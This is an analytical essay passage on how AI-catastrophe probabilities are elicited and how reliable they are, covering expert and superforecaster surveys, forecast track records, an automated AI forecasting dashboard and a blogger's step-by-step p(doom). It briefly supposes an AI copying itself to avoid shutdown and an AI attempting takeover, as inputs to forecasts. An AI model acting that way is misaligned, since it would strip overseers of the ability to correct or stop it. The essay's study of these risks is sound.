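Because new facts are a better test than old arguments, the institute had the 22 participants look for events before 2030 that would change their figures most. One of the strongest events was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning whether an evaluator had found this would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned expert, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced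 75 more such questions.

Both groups would also have changed their estimates if their peers had changed their minds. That could be sensible, since other informed people's opinions are evidence, but it would also happen if the percentages were signs of group membership.

People change their figures a good deal when told to assume that AI will advance quickly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

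| Experts' assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row lies between the other two, as it should. For 2050 and 2100, the estimated probability of the catastrophe is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found a similar pattern among biologists and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

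If the percentages only signaled seriousness, they wouldn't need to change with such details, so this favors reading them as quantities. The repeated factor of five is slightly suspicious, though. The steps from 1% to 5% and from 2% to 10% are both between popular round figures, and some experts may have chosen the next one up to mean "a lot worse".

Saying in advance how a figure would change is also easier than changing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts on the panel who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53% between two surveys. If progress stays rapid, the same experts' catastrophe figures should move toward the bottom row of the table.

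### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI progress. Three concerned scores on standard AI tests, and the fourth was when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

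| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The likelihood ratio measures how much this favors the experts. For the Olympiad alone, it is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes are independent, and the same general speed-up in AI led to all of them. The true ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

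Later forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

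The superforecasters' extinction figures may also be too low, since experts who assume rapid progress give much higher ones. But as Nathan Lambert argued about researchers at AI companies, being right about what AI will be able to do may not help much in predicting whether it will kill everyone.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. Their median forecasts for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but the 2024 price was $7.50. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

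The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower figures for the long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, so a listener can't use the near-term results to decide which side to believe about 2100. The exception was the college graduates, among whom the more accurate tended to give lower figures. Participants who were better at predicting what the others would say also gave lower figures, but this is a skill at reading people and may have little to do with AI. A reader of the original announcement offered contrary evidence, naming several forecasters with outstanding recent records whose figures for AI risk were above the average superforecaster's. That was a handful of cases, and the reader admitted to sharing those forecasters' views.

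The missing correlation counts against treating the figures as expert measurements, because skill at forecasting should then pull people toward the same answer. It is consistent with people using the figures to signal how seriously they take the risk, but also with honest estimates of something that short-term forecasting skill doesn't help predict. The 38 questions may also be too few to reveal a weak correlation, and more questions will have answers in 2030.

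### AI forecasters and smaller disasters

On 11 September 2026, three days after Evan Hubinger's post, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. Four leading AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimate the probabilities of a long list of possible harms, and a public dashboard shows the median of their estimates. Every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

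The largest disaster is an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' forecasts at launch were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 forecasts were higher than those of human experts who had been told to assume rapid progress. The implied yearly risk rises from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.28% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to about 0.13% for the rest of the century. So the forecasts vary with the period in the question. They also include estimates of how new information would change them. If AI abilities in March 2027 are toward the high end of each model's forecast, the estimated risk by the end of 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

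The models' estimates can be consistent without being accurate, and they differ considerably between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The models may also be repeating what people have written, as Kauk suspected of those that put existential risk at 10%. A web search will find many human estimates, some of them misreported. The institute's own launch post describes Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction, although Amodei was talking about the chance of things going "really, really badly".

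The best reason to take the models seriously is their record on ordinary questions. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at such questions, and that researchers need to learn how quickly this success fades on less ordinary ones. A question about a catastrophe in 2050 is among the least ordinary a forecaster can face.

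AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters should help with this. The thresholds start far below the death of a tenth of humanity, and each can be met by deaths or equivalent damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Over several years, the dashboard will build up a track record on the smaller disasters. If the models prove well calibrated on harms of $1 billion and then $10 billion, it would be reasonable to trust them somewhat more at $100 billion. This argument weakens with each step up, though, and may not hold for extinction.

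The institute's human panel has also forecast a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and superforecasters gave it 70%, although superforecasters consistently give lower probabilities than experts for catastrophes and extinction. If people were only signaling that they found AI alarming, or that they found the alarm silly, the experts would probably have given the higher number here too. Both groups also thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. For the experts, this implies about a 16% chance (0.25 × 62%) of the event by 2031, which everyone will be able to check.

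### Figures built from steps

Most people who give a catastrophe percentage estimate it directly, as Geoffrey Hinton does with his gut feeling of 10 to 20%. One blogger instead built a p(doom) of 17.42% from separate judgments, so a reader can change one of them and see how the final figure changes.

The first version, in 2025, came to 2.76%. It used a list by Liron Shapira of eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason to expect no AI catastrophe. The blogger gave a 15% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, 20% that developers would catch a dangerous AI in time, 50% that AI wouldn't try to take over, and 20% that researchers can learn to control superintelligence. Three other claims got 1% each. If doom requires all eight of these to be false, its probability is

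0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.99³ = 18.5%.

The blogger's own flowchart gave 30.63% from the same judgments, presumably because it counted other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI they do control. Connecting the steps differently therefore changes the answer by more than half.

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps also matter. Adding five percentage points to each of the first five numbers in the formula raises the product from 18.5% to 26.0%, and subtracting five points from each lowers it to 12.8%. Nobody can tell a 70% chance from a 75% chance that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness, and the blogger admitted to having "no clue" about the philosophy behind that step.

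The blogger then multiplied 30.63% by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. Together these cut the figure by 91%, so, as a reader pointed out, the result could not have exceeded 9% whatever the blogger thought about the eleven claims.

A year later the blogger dropped that method. The steps now gave 42.22%, and the blogger averaged this with the superforecasters' 0.88%, giving their figure a weight of 60%:

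0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The table shows how far each result moves when one choice changes.

| Starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2.76% | Multiply the eight steps straight through | 1.7% |
| | Apply the three adjustments to the odds, the correct method for Bayes factors | 3.8% |
| | Use 0.5 for the superforecasters instead of 0.2 | 6.9% |
| | Make no adjustments | 30.6% |
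| Second version, 17.42% | Keep the first version's adjustments | 3.8% |
| | Average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities | 4.9% |
| | Give the superforecasters a weight of 80% | 9.1% |
| | Ignore the superforecasters | 42.2% |

The blogger called the 60% weight largely arbitrary and mentioned averaging on a logarithmic scale as a reasonable alternative. The superforecasters' figures don't quite match the question either. The 0.12% behind the first version came from a group the institute had recruited for its skepticism, and the 0.88% is the estimated chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2050, which is more likely than extinction.

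The conclusion may also have come before the calculation. The blogger already believed the risk was between 1 and 5%, and the first result fell in the middle of that range. The blogger noticed this and denied aiming for it. But someone who expected 3% and got 30% will naturally look for reasons to adjust the result, and may stop looking once the number seems right.

The blogger was plainly trying to estimate a quantity, since someone who only wanted to show concern wouldn't need any of this work and wouldn't have published a correction when the method turned out to be wrong. The final figure still falls within Hinton's 10 to 20%, so the steps haven't made it more exact than a gut feeling. They are useful because they show that the figure depends mostly on how far to trust the superforecasters. Trusting them completely gives less than 1%, while ignoring them gives 42%.
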